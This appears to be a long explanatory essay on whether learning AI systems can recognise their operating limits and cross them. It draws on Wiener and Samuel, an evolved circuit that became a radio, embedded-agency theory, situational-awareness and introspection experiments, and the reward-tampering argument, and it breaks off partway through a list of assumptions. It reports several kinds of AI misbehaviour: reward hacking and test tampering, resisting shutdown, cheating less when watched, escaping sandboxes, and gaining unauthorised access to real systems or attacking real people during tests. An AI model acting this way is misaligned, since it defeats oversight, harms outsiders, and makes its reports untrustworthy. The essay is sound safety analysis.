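# Could a self-learning AI recognise its own limits and act outside them, and what would follow?

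## What does it mean for an AI to step outside its operating space?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do tasks people use their minds for, such as writing, planning or proving theorems. Most of today's systems are self-learning, which means their behaviour comes mainly from training on data or from trial and error rather than from hand-written rules. Every such system has an operating space, which is the set of actions, tools, information and places its designers intend it to use. Scientists argued in print in 1960, when the best learning machines played checkers, about whether such a machine could recognise the limits of that space and act outside them. The question became practical in 2026, when AI systems got out of environments their developers had built to test them. People have proposed outcomes ranging from lasting human control, through shutdown, to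 human extinction.

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "outside", which can mean beyond what a machine can physically do, what its designers intended, or what they permitted.

A program is a series of operations on a physical machine, so it can never step outside what is physically possible for that machine. An AI can reach a computer that nobody expected it to reach only if there is a route. Talk of an AI "breaking its programming" often wrongly suggests that software can suspend the workings of the chip it runs on.

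Going outside the designers' intentions is easy by comparison, and ordinary faulty software does it daily. Suppose a firm gives an AI system the password to its customer database and asks it to merge duplicate entries. With that password, the system could also delete the whole database. Nobody at the firm intends that, whether or not anyone wrote a rule against it. If the system gets the number of duplicates to zero by deleting thousands of customers, it has left its operating space. If its instructions also prohibited deleting customers, it has gone beyond its permissions too. Permissions can also be narrower than the designers' intentions. For example, a hastily written rule against altering records would forbid the merging that the firm wanted.

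Engineers make a similar distinction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international list of research problems, has one heading for defining a system's purpose and another for checking that the system works as specified. A system can pass that check and still do the wrong thing if its specification is incomplete.

### How a system comes to do things that nobody wrote

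A programmer can at least read the instructions in hand-written software and look for places where they differ from what somebody intended. This is much harder with learning systems because of how engineers build them.

At the centre of a modern AI system is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, the weights, which determine what output the program produces for any input. They start out random, so the first outputs are noise. Training is the process that adjusts them. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, trains first on text. The program receives a passage with the next word hidden and assigns a probability to every word that might follow. A formula turns the probability *p* that it gave to the true word into an error, *E* = −log *p*. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives an error of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about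 4.6. The training software then works out, for each weight *w*, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × ∂*E*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. Repeating this step over a vast amount of text produces a program that predicts well, and predicting well requires a good deal of what looks like knowledge.

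A later stage works by trial and error. The system attempts a task, such as repairing faulty software, and a check scores the attempt, for instance by testing the repaired software or asking a human judge which of two answers is better. This score is called the reward. The training software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. The word "reward" is slightly misleading, because it refers to a number inside the training software that can shape what a system does without the system ever receiving or wanting it.

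The designers' intentions affect the weights only through the data and the score. When the score differs from what the designers intended, training follows the score, so a system can learn to score highly in ways that defeat the score's purpose (reward hacking). Written instructions don't avoid this problem, because an instruction such as "do not edit the tests" works only to the extent that training has made the system likely to follow such instructions.

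Developers usually stop adjusting a system's weights before they release it. The released system has finished learning in that sense, but its behaviour can still change. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, an essay on an online forum for AI safety, explains this with a distinction from control engineering. An open-loop machine carries out its plan whatever happens, because its outputs never come back to it as inputs, while a closed-loop machine receives its results and can adjust to them. A language model receives its own earlier output as input, and many systems also keep notes between sessions, so a model with fixed weights is less open-loop than it looks. One reader of the essay objected that a closed loop in the proper sense also needs some evaluation of how well the output served a goal. That objection seems right about a plain chatbot but much weaker for an agent.

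An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and reacting to results. The model writes a command, ordinary software executes it and adds the outcome to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. If a command fails, the error message appears in the input, so the model can try something different without any change to its weights. Agents worry people more than chatbots do because this autonomy makes it harder for anyone to step in before a failure does harm. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* highlights this concern from that year's international scientific assessment.

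Developers therefore train and test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems. This is typically a simulated computer with its own files and programs, running inside a real one, with either no internet connection or a closely filtered one. An instruction forbids an action but leaves it possible, whereas a sandbox is meant to make it impossible, so that the agent can do only what its designers intended. When an agent gets out anyway, it has used something the computer could always do but the designers mistakenly thought they had made impossible.

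### Lovelace, Wiener, Samuel and Hofstadter

The belief that a machine cannot go beyond its maker's orders is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people know how to order it to perform. In the same notes she says that it could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, provided somebody knew the series of operations, and that it could switch from one course to another according to an intermediate result. So she was not claiming that machines cannot surprise anyone, though later writers have often read her that way. She was right about that kind of machine, but learning systems don't meet her condition that somebody knows the operations.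 Engineers know how to order the training that produces the steps by which a language model drafts a contract, but nobody knows how to write out the steps themselves.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought it dangerous to believe that nothing comes out of a machine except what someone put in, and to take comfort from this that people could always interfere. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He was writing as computers spread through American industry. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, counts seven general-purpose digital machines in manufacturing in 1951 and 7,500 a decade later.

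Wiener drew his evidence from checkers programs. The simplest game-playing program gives a numerical weight to each of several factors, such as pieces gained and mobility, and makes the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops from time to time to review its past games, works out which weights would have best matched the won games, and plays on with those weights. Training and acting are therefore already separate. After 10 to 20 hours, such a machine could beat the person who had programmed it, and Wiener concluded that it had escaped its maker's "completely effective control".

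A machine that surpasses its maker at the intended task is still inside its operating space. In the checkers case, winning was exactly what the programmer wanted the machine to do.

Wiener's better argument concerned speed and purpose. Machines act faster than people can follow, so people may understand what is happening only after the damage is done, as when a driver sees the wall too late to stop the car. An off switch does not help someone who lacks the information to know when to use it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points even if the country does not survive.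 Both machines would do harm without disobeying anyone. In such cases, Wiener wrote, people must make certain beforehand that the goal they give the machine is "the purpose which we really desire".

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the learning checkers program, replied in the same journal four months later. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* quotes the central passage of his reply. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or are subsidiary intentions that follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer laid down. To think otherwise, he said, one must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

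This was a fair description of Samuel's own program. It adjusted the importance of factors that people had given it to consider, and Wiener himself granted that the repertory of factors was rigid. But in his clause about subsidiary intentions, Samuel conceded more than he seems to have noticed. The war machine that sacrifices the country for a victory on points is acting on a subsidiary intention, one that follows from its programmed goal by its programmed rules, so Wiener's disaster requires neither will nor magic. Programmers also specify less of a program now than they did in 1960. The builders of a neural network specify its general layout and training procedure, but not the factors that the weights end up tracking, which researchers have to look for afterwards.

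Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field neither a myth nor a threat to man. His view had not changed two decades later, when Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged his fears largely unjustified. That judgement is hard to dispute on the record up to 1981. Oddly, Samuel also criticised Wiener for expecting too little of computers in 1952, when Wiener treated tasks that were merely difficult for them as impossible. Wiener was less alarmist than Samuel made him out to be. He told an interviewer, in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, that machines might well get the upper hand, but he blamed the danger on human intellectual laziness about what machines can and cannot do.

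The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter discussed Samuel's reply in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), in passages collected in Rutgers University's *Lecture 6 Quotes*. His example is a program in LISP, a programming language that lets a program edit its own text as data. At the LISP level, the program rewrites itself. One level down, the only program running is the interpreter, which carries out the LISP instructions and never changes, so the self-modification is just a change in data. Hofstadter thought people were much the same, since they revise their habits of thought, and even the rules by which they revise them, while their neurons keep working exactly as before.

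A program that rewrites all of its own code still runs by the fixed rules of the machine beneath it, so it cannot do anything physically impossible. But those rules do little to stop it from doing things people did not intend or permit, just as the chemistry of neurons, which is the same in an embezzler and an honest clerk, does not prevent embezzlement.

Hofstadter also disputed Samuel's argument about the will. He took Samuel to be arguing that a machine could have desires of its own only if it had programmed itself from nothing, which is absurd. Hofstadter replied that people did not program themselves from nothing either, yet they have desires, so having a programmer does not show that a machine lacks a will. He thought machines might one day have wills because of how they were organised. Whether or not he was right, a machine does not need a will to leave its operating space, since a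 circuit of ten transistors has done so.

### The circuit that became a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Paul Layzell's attempt to make an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second (25 kHz). He wanted to do this without capacitors, which engineers normally use for the timing, so he left the design to an evolutionary algorithm, a form of trial and error modelled on natural selection. A PC controlled a grid of electronic switches that could connect ten transistors on a board in any combination. It set up one candidate circuit after another on the board, measured each circuit's output and scored it. Higher-scoring designs were more likely to supply the material for the next generation.

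The score, or fitness, plays the part that reward plays in training an AI system:

fitness = *a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|), if *f* is above 60 Hz

fitness = *a*, if *f* is 60 Hz or below

In this formula, *a* is the strength of the output, *f* its average frequency, *f*min and *f*max the lowest and highest of 20 readings, and *k* a constant. The last bracket is largest when the circuit hits the target frequency, and the ratio lowers the score if the frequency wavers. Layzell included the separate *a* term to reward any strong output, even noise, because randomly wired transistors almost never oscillate and evolution could not get started in early trials. The 60 Hz threshold guarded against the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply, which the measuring equipment might otherwise have registered as an oscillation.

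Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators, within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but with an oscilloscope the experimenters found only a faint signal whose frequency jumped about. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from PCs elsewhere in the laboratory instead of generating their own signal. Each measurement lasted two thousandths of a second, and the waves were steady enough over that time to earn a good score. The copper tracks of the circuit board served as the aerial.

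The board could always have worked as an aerial, but nobody had thought of it as one. Bird and Layzell point out that this could hardly have happened in a simulation, because the experimenter decides in advance which parts of the world can affect a simulated circuit and would have had to include the radio waves. A physical circuit is exposed to its surroundings whether or not the experimenter knows what can affect it. Even the successful oscillators are not fully understood. The experimenters simulated one with all the stray electrical effects they expected in the real circuit, and the simulated version did not oscillate.

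The radio was plainly outside the operating space Layzell intended, since he wanted a circuit that made a signal and got one that received somebody else's. Other circuits in these experiments are harder to place. Some worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because it formed part of their electrical path. Some oscillated correctly until a soldering iron on a nearby workbench was disconnected from the mains. These circuits produced the output Layzell had asked for and would have passed a check of that output alone, but they succeeded from outside their operating space because they depended on equipment that nobody meant to be part of the circuit.

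No rule forbade picking up signals from the PCs. The only thing resembling an instruction was the fitness formula, which the radio satisfied. As tends to happen, the experimenters foresaw one stray signal, mains hum, and set a threshold to exclude it, but a different stray signal fell within the permitted range. One could fairly object that they had deliberately left the means open, so no means could be out of bounds. Bird later wrote, with colleagues, that the behaviour was possible only because they had relaxed many conventional engineering constraints. The objection holds for the choice of components, but it doesn't change the fact that the circuit was a receiver rather than an oscillator.

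Samuel could correctly have said that the radio came directly from a term Layzell had put in the formula, and Wiener could just as correctly have said that the formula was an imitation of what Layzell wanted.

Nor did anybody lose control of it, since someone could have stopped it by pulling the plug. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is very hard or impossible. The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses the term in much this way, according to a summary from ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) instead describes models that diverge so far from authorised constraints that a human operator can no longer prevent or contain the results. A case like Wiener's war machine breaks no constraint, so it might not count under the institute's definition,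 however many people died. It would count under the first definition once nobody could call it off and regaining control was very hard or impossible. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found similar disagreements across the literature, with some definitions based on reliable oversight and others on whether there is any clear path to regaining control. It proposed three degrees instead: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

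Under any of these definitions, a system must do more than depart from what its designers intended. The scenarios in the international report, as Inside Privacy describes them, involve systems that can evade oversight and carry out long-term plans, which a circuit of ten transistors cannot do.

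## Can a learning system work out what limits it is under?

The circuit that became a radio left its operating space without a model of where that space ended. A system with such a model could look for gaps in its limits, or keep to them only while somebody was checking. To form the model, it would have to include itself among the things it learns about, which the standard mathematics of learning agents does not allow for.

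### The player outside the game

Reinforcement learning, the theory behind training by reward, divides everything into an agent and an environment. The agent takes actions and receives observations and rewards from the environment. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, call such agents "decoupled" because the theory treats the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) as separate from the environment.

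AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, takes this division to its extreme. It is a mathematical definition of an ideal learner, and nobody could run it. AIXI begins with every computer program that might be producing its observations, drops those that don't match what it has observed so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. In simplified form, it rates a possible action *a* by

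value(*a*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) × *R*(*q*, *a*)

and takes the action with the highest value. The sum covers every remaining program *q*. Here ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one, and *R*(*q*, *a*) is the total reward that *q* would pay out if AIXI did *a* now and followed its best plan afterwards.

No computer, however powerful, can evaluate this sum exactly, but everything on AIXI's list is an ordinary program, so AIXI can't appear on its own list. One of the programs might describe a hammer falling on a computer in a machine room, but none of them describes the hammer changing how AIXI picks its next action. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses the buttons but is not in the game. Similarly,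 AIXI can represent only part of its reward channel. It could learn that a person at a keyboard awards the points and that flattery raises them, but it can't represent the last step, where the agent receives the number and adds it up.

This is not reassuring, because the separation between agent and environment is an assumption of the theory, and a real system's processor is part of the world. Language models also don't fit the two-box picture well. An agent's commands and their results both end up in the model's input, so one network can predict both, and Meulemans and colleagues describe current agents as joint predictors of actions and observations. Such a model's training text also contains a great deal about computers, AI companies and language models.

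### An agent made of parts

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes what changes when an agent is part of the world it acts on. It contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his head, with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to change. No clean boundary separates Emmy from her surroundings. She is made of the same material as everything else, so other things can damage her and she can alter herself. She is also smaller than her world, so she can't store a complete model of it. This rules out the usual method of learning from evidence, which starts with a list of complete hypotheses about the world and crosses off the false ones.

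The mathematical repairs so far work mainly for ideal agents. An obvious repair is to have AIXI predict its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. Wyeth and Hutter examined this version in about the simplest environment possible, one that repeats the agent's last action back to it. The agent can fail to learn even this if an adversary picks the actions. Making its probabilities add up to one, which the original mathematics does not require, fixes the problem for deterministic environments. A more elaborate version uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle so that AIXI's hypotheses can include agents of its own kind. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this version, but it still assumes unlimited computing power, which Emmy does not have.

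Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, considered an agent of limited means. The memory of such an agent is in the world, where something else can change it, and the agent can't always tell whether this has happened. Nor can it calculate what it would do with a faster processor, because it would need the faster processor for the calculation. Hibbard proposed that the agent should learn about itself from its past, as it learns about everything else. It keeps a record that pairs each action with a score for how things went from then on:

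*a*₁, *v*₁, *a*₂, *v*₂, …, *a*ₜ, *v*ₜ

Each *v* is a weighted sum of how good the later outcomes were by the agent's own standard. The agent then searches for the program that best explains the record, favouring simple ones, and uses it to predict the score of its next action. If extra memory led to better results in the past, the program should predict good results from acquiring more, although nobody told the agent that memory matters.

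Hibbard argues that this isn't circular, even though the agent doing the modelling is also in the model, because an agent with a limited record and limited resources only learns approximate models of itself and the world. His argument seems right. A more serious weakness is that no agent's record includes its own destruction, so it would have to infer that limit from lesser damage or from what happened to others. A system trained on human writing can at least read about machines that people switched off.

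### The machine that does the opposite

Even with a better method than Hibbard's, a machine's knowledge of itself could not be perfect in every case. Suppose a machine must light one of two lamps at noon and predict beforehand which one it will light, but it is wired to light whichever lamp it did not predict. However much it knows about its own wiring, it will either predict wrongly or fail to predict in time.

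This is a diagonal argument, a type of proof that goes back to Georg Cantor in 1891. Alan Turing used a related method in 1936 to show that no program can work out, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved similar limits for physical devices that observe, predict or remember, whatever the laws of physics are. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) describes a laboratory version, in which a controller picks the setting that makes the experiment record the opposite of the predicted result. This obstacle comes from self-reference and would remain without quantum randomness.

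Most real decisions have a deadline. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) reports the physicist Seth Lloyd's conclusion that a program can in principle predict every decision made within a time limit, but that a decider can't know its own decision in advance without in effect going through the whole process of deciding. In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), Lloyd also argues that outsiders must on average do at least as much computing as the decider to predict its decision.

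An outsider who has the resources to do this is better placed than the machine itself. Ord and Kieu, in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*, stress that the contradiction arises only when a machine has to compute its own diagonal function. A bystander who knows the wiring of the two-lamp machine can work out its prediction and name the other lamp, provided nobody feeds the answer back into the machine. A system might even notice that somebody is predicting it. Hibbard gives the example of matching pennies, a game in which two players each lay down a coin and one of them wins if the coins match. A player whose model shows that every choice will lose may infer that a stronger opponent is predicting its choices, and start choosing at random.

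Too much self-knowledge also causes trouble. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and is already certain that it will take the five. To estimate what the ten would bring, it divides the probability of taking the ten and getting some result by the probability of taking the ten. Both probabilities are zero, so the answer is undefined. An agent that reasons by logical proof can do worse and take the five because it has validly proved that taking the ten would yield nothing. The proof is valid because the statement that it takes the ten is false, and anything follows from a false statement.

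### How little an escape requires

These results offer little protection. They concern perfect prediction of one's own choices, or consistent reasoning about them, and an agent needs neither to get out of a sandbox. An agent that knows one way out can leave without understanding the rest of the sandbox or how its own mind works. It needs facts such as whether it can reach another computer and what its password gives access to, and it can learn many of these by trying things.

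Leaving unnoticed is harder, because the system has to be right about every monitor and alarm, and it may have no way to find out about one it has never set off. So a partial model of its limits may be enough for a system to get out but not to stay out. How much today's systems know about their situation is an empirical question.

### What language models know about their situation

A system's situational awareness is its knowledge of what it is, where it runs, and whether people are training, testing or using it. In 2024, Laine and colleagues published a set of test questions called the Situational Awareness Dataset. They divided situational awareness into a system's knowledge of itself, plausible inferences about its present situation, and actions that fit both.

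Questioning a model is a flawed way to find out what it knows about itself, because a chatbot that correctly names its maker may only be repeating its training text, and a model that recognises a test may have seen the questions before. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded the quality of published experiments in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* and found that the studies offered as evidence of situational awareness had not separated self-knowledge from memorised text. They also doubted whether Laine's questions measure anything distinct, because scores on them correlate moderately with scores on a test of general knowledge.

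Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness "weakly implausible". Three of the six studies they assessed gave evidence against it, two weakly supported it, and they judged the sixth too flawed to count as evidence. In the study they thought strongest, by Phuong and colleagues in 2025, models in a constrained environment failed tasks that required situational awareness.

The rating is fragile. Of the eight properties that Uuk and colleagues assessed, this was the only one whose rating changed direction depending on how strict the grader was, ranging from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible". *Looking inward: Language models can learn about themselves by introspection* was presumably meant as evidence for the property, but Uuk and colleagues counted it among the evidence against because its results did not generalise reliably. The assessment also covers only systems available up to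 mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

Memorised text is a bigger problem for studying machine self-knowledge than for judging whether a system could escape, because facts about its limits can be useful to a system even if it learned them from text. To use them, the system must be able to apply what it has read to the particular machine it is running on. Tasks in a working environment come closer to testing that ability than a questionnaire does, so the failures that Phuong and colleagues found are the best evidence on the sceptical side, at least for models of that generation.

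### Experiments on introspection

Another group of experiments avoids the problem of memorised text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested models from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept to a model's activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it works, and then asked the model about its internal state. The model could not have learned from its training text which pattern Lindsey had added. In some circumstances the models answered correctly.

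*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a similar effect in a freely downloadable model with 32 billion weights. When the researchers asked whether anyone had injected a concept, the model's most likely answer was "no" whether they had or not. When they also explained how a model might access its own earlier states, it detected 39.9 per cent of the injections, while the rate of false alarms rose by only 0.6 per cent. A test that only asks the question can therefore miss the ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Rivera and Africa in which a little extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5 per cent, with no false alarms.

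It is debatable whether this counts as introspection. Lindsey's definition requires a report to be accurate and to depend on the internal state it describes. The dependence must be internal, so a model that only notices something odd in its earlier output doesn't qualify. The model must also have some representation of the state, beyond a direct translation of the state into words. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) offers only indirect evidence on this last requirement, although its experiments identified internal components that influence whether a model reports an injection. Lederman and Mahowald reproduced the effect in open models and investigated a more mundane explanation, in which the injected pattern makes the text the model is processing seem improbable, and the model infers from this that something is wrong.

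Even if the more mundane explanation is right, the model has detected that somebody tampered with it. This matters in practice because researchers have proposed altering activations to stop models from recognising tests, and a model that detects the alteration has a new clue that it is being tested. The experiments don't show that a model can find the limits of a sandbox. Lindsey also warns that injecting concepts puts models in an unnatural setting, so it is unclear how far the results apply to ordinary use.

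### Suspecting a test

In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), noted that models were distinguishing test settings from real use more often. That December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, often before their release, published a more striking result in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). One of its tests was an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In 96 per cent of runs, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

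This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models have no inkling of their situation, but a model can consider that it is being tested without knowing whether it is. A model that suspected a test everywhere would score 100 per cent without being able to tell tests from real use. The 96 per cent figure alone doesn't show whether a model can tell them apart, because that also depends on how often it suspects a test in real use. If that rate is *f*, the suspicion multiplies the odds that the model really is in a test by 0.96/*f*. The odds rise 24-fold if *f* is 4 per cent and don't change if *f* is 96 per cent.

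Other evidence suggests that it is more than a habit. Anthropic has looked for test awareness in its models' internal states as well as in what they write. A reviewer with tools for reading those states went through transcripts of behavioural tests, and a judge scored each one. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Shaping a choice is a stricter standard than considering the possibility of a test, so the figure does not conflict with AISI's. cheema complains, reasonably, that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

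*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that put Claude models in a honeypot, a test that offers an obvious chance to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 also rarely cheated in most of peralice's other honeypots, but it exploited the flaws in an ordinary programming task. peralice calls these results, from a couple of days' work, very tentative, and the added line gave the model information that it would otherwise have had to work out. Still, the results are what one would expect from a system that adjusts its behaviour to whether somebody is watching for cheating.

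A system's suspicion that it is being tested is therefore a useful part of its model of its own limits, because it helps the system judge whether anyone will notice a breach. But it is far from a complete model, since a system can be certain that it is in a test and still not know which computers it can reach, which actions its designers have forbidden or where the test ends.

It can also be wrong about the last of these. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. They were wrong about where the limit lay when they crossed it. Suspecting a test can give an agent less reason to be careful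 if it believes that nothing around it is real.

A correct picture may not be enough to prevent this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studies an incident in AISI's testing in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The relevant knowledge was evidently available to the model in those situations, although answering a question correctly is different from using the answer during a task.

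## Why would it leave its limits if nobody told it to?

A system that knows a way past a limit still needs a reason to take it. Researchers have described three ways in which a learning system could cross its limits without an instruction. Training may have reinforced crossing a limit because doing so scored well. The system may have a goal that is easier to reach with more time or resources. Or it may discover that its reward comes from a sensor whose input it can control.

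### Cheating that paid off in training

Reward hacking requires the least sophistication. Suppose an agent in training has to repair faulty software, and a set of automatic tests scores each attempt. An honest repair passes half the time. Tampering with the tests works every time, but at first the agent tries it only once for every thousand honest attempts. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that each round of training multiplies the probability of an approach in proportion to its average score. The odds of tampering then double every round:

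odds after *n* rounds = (1/1,000) × (1/0.5)^*n*

After ten rounds the agent tampers about as often as it makes an honest repair, and after twenty it tampers about a thousand times as often. These numbers are invented and real training is much messier, but the agent can learn to tamper without knowing that tampering is off limits and without anyone suggesting it. Developers can prevent this if they keep the agent from ever trying tampering during training, so that there is nothing to strengthen, or if their tests catch the tampering and score it zero, so that training weeds it out. Training can still strengthen tricks that the agent stumbles on and the developers did not think to check for.

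*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, by the law professor Peter Salib (2024), recounts an old example of programs that lost points for getting killed while learning to play video games. They developed complicated attacks that crashed the game software when they were about to lose. By 2024 the AI company DeepMind had collected 83 cases of this general kind. Language models now do similar things in ordinary work. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current systems routinely write the expected answers straight into their programs, train on the test questions and play down problems with their results.

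*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes a more controlled version, in which experimenters built four games, each with a different kind of loophole, such as a flawed measure of success or a chance for the model to grade itself. Models trained on these games often learned to exploit the loopholes, though nobody had told them to.

Reward hacking is a better explanation for an agent cheating on a programming task than for one planning its way out of a sandbox, because a trick learned in training should mostly reappear in situations that resemble training. But if the training tasks contain many different obstacles and the agent is usually rewarded for getting round them, training might strengthen a general persistence in getting round obstacles. That persistence could extend to security restrictions, which can look much like other obstacles.

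### Time and resources help with almost any aim

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that machines with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom's best-known example is a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible. It can't make any after its owner unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if it places no value on its own existence. More metal, money and computing power would also help it. Much the same is true of a machine meant to cure a disease. Philosophers call staying switched on and gaining resources instrumental goals, because a system would seek them as a means to something else.

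Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of ability can in principle go with any goal. If that is right, a machine doesn't come to care about people simply by becoming more intelligent.

In Salib's more domestic example, a robot that cleans rooms learns to use the vacuum cleaner it finds in each house. When a house doesn't have one, the robot steals one from somewhere else. Nobody ever rewarded it for theft, but stealing the vacuum cleaner lets it do the cleaning it was rewarded for.

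Bostrom argues that even a machine with a modest goal could keep using more resources, as the economist Joshua Gans (2018) explains in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. A machine told to make exactly one million paperclips can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, so it could always use more resources for another recount. The argument applies only to a machine that would use any amount of resources for even a tiny increase in the probability of success. A machine that needed only 99.9 per cent certainty would stop counting and use no more resources.

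The general argument establishes that time and resources would be useful to a system, but that is not enough to predict what the system will do. It must also plan far enough ahead for the resources to be useful, expect to get away with taking them, and not have been trained to have a stronger aversion to the methods involved. An agent with a twenty-minute task has little use for a data centre, but a password it was not meant to have could still be useful. In controlled tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, which is consistent with the argument but does not prove it. Some researchers have tried to design systems that would gain nothing by interfering.

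### The magic box

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter (who introduced AIXI) and Michael Osborne published the third argument, which concerns reward itself, in *AI Magazine* in 2022, and Cohen and Hutter summarised it for general readers in The Conversation. They suppose that the designers have an impossible device, a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and the agent receives the number in the picture as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience which actions raise that reward.

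Two explanations soon fit everything the agent has experienced: its reward equals the number on the box, or it equals the number the camera sees. Nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, so the two numbers have always been the same, and the agent can't tell from past data which explanation is right. It could test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. Its reward would then match the number on the paper, because the equipment sets the reward from what the camera sees.

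Whether the experiment is worth doing depends on four quantities: the probability *p* that the camera is what counts, the gain *g* at each step if it is, the number of steps *T* that the agent cares about, and the cost *c* of trying. The agent should try if

*p* × *g* × *T* > *c*

Suppose, for illustration, that the box usually shows 0.5 and the agent thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its reward depends on what the camera sees. If it does, the agent could show the camera a 1 from then on and gain an extra 0.5 per step. Over 1,000 steps, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5. If the agent loses one step's reward, 0.5, by running the experiment, the expected gain is ten times the loss. An agent that cared about only the next 100 steps would expect to break even. One that cared about only the next five would not run the experiment, because its expected gain would be just 0.025.

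Once the agent has done the experiment, the world matters to it only insofar as it affects the camera. Its best plan is to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible, which means keeping away anyone who might remove the paper. This again gives it instrumental goals, such as acquiring more energy, because there is always some remaining danger to the camera, like an asteroid, that more energy could help guard against.

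In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the interviewers asked Cohen whether a clever agent would simply change the reward number in its own memory. He replied that people would notice and shut the agent down, so changing the number would be a poor way to get high reward in the long run unless the agent also secured the computer.

In the same interview Cohen goes through the six assumptions behind the argument:

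1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. An agent that has to handle unfamiliar tasks probably needs to do this, but a system with one narrow job may not.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it sees the value of finding things out. Cohen has designed an agent that does not plan this way, but he expects ordinary progress in the field to produce agents that do.
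3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the box. A chess program does have such a bias, because "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than any explanation that involves the Earth and a computer on it.
4. Experiments are cheap. For a very short-sighted agent they aren't, since even a brief experiment takes up much of the time it cares about.
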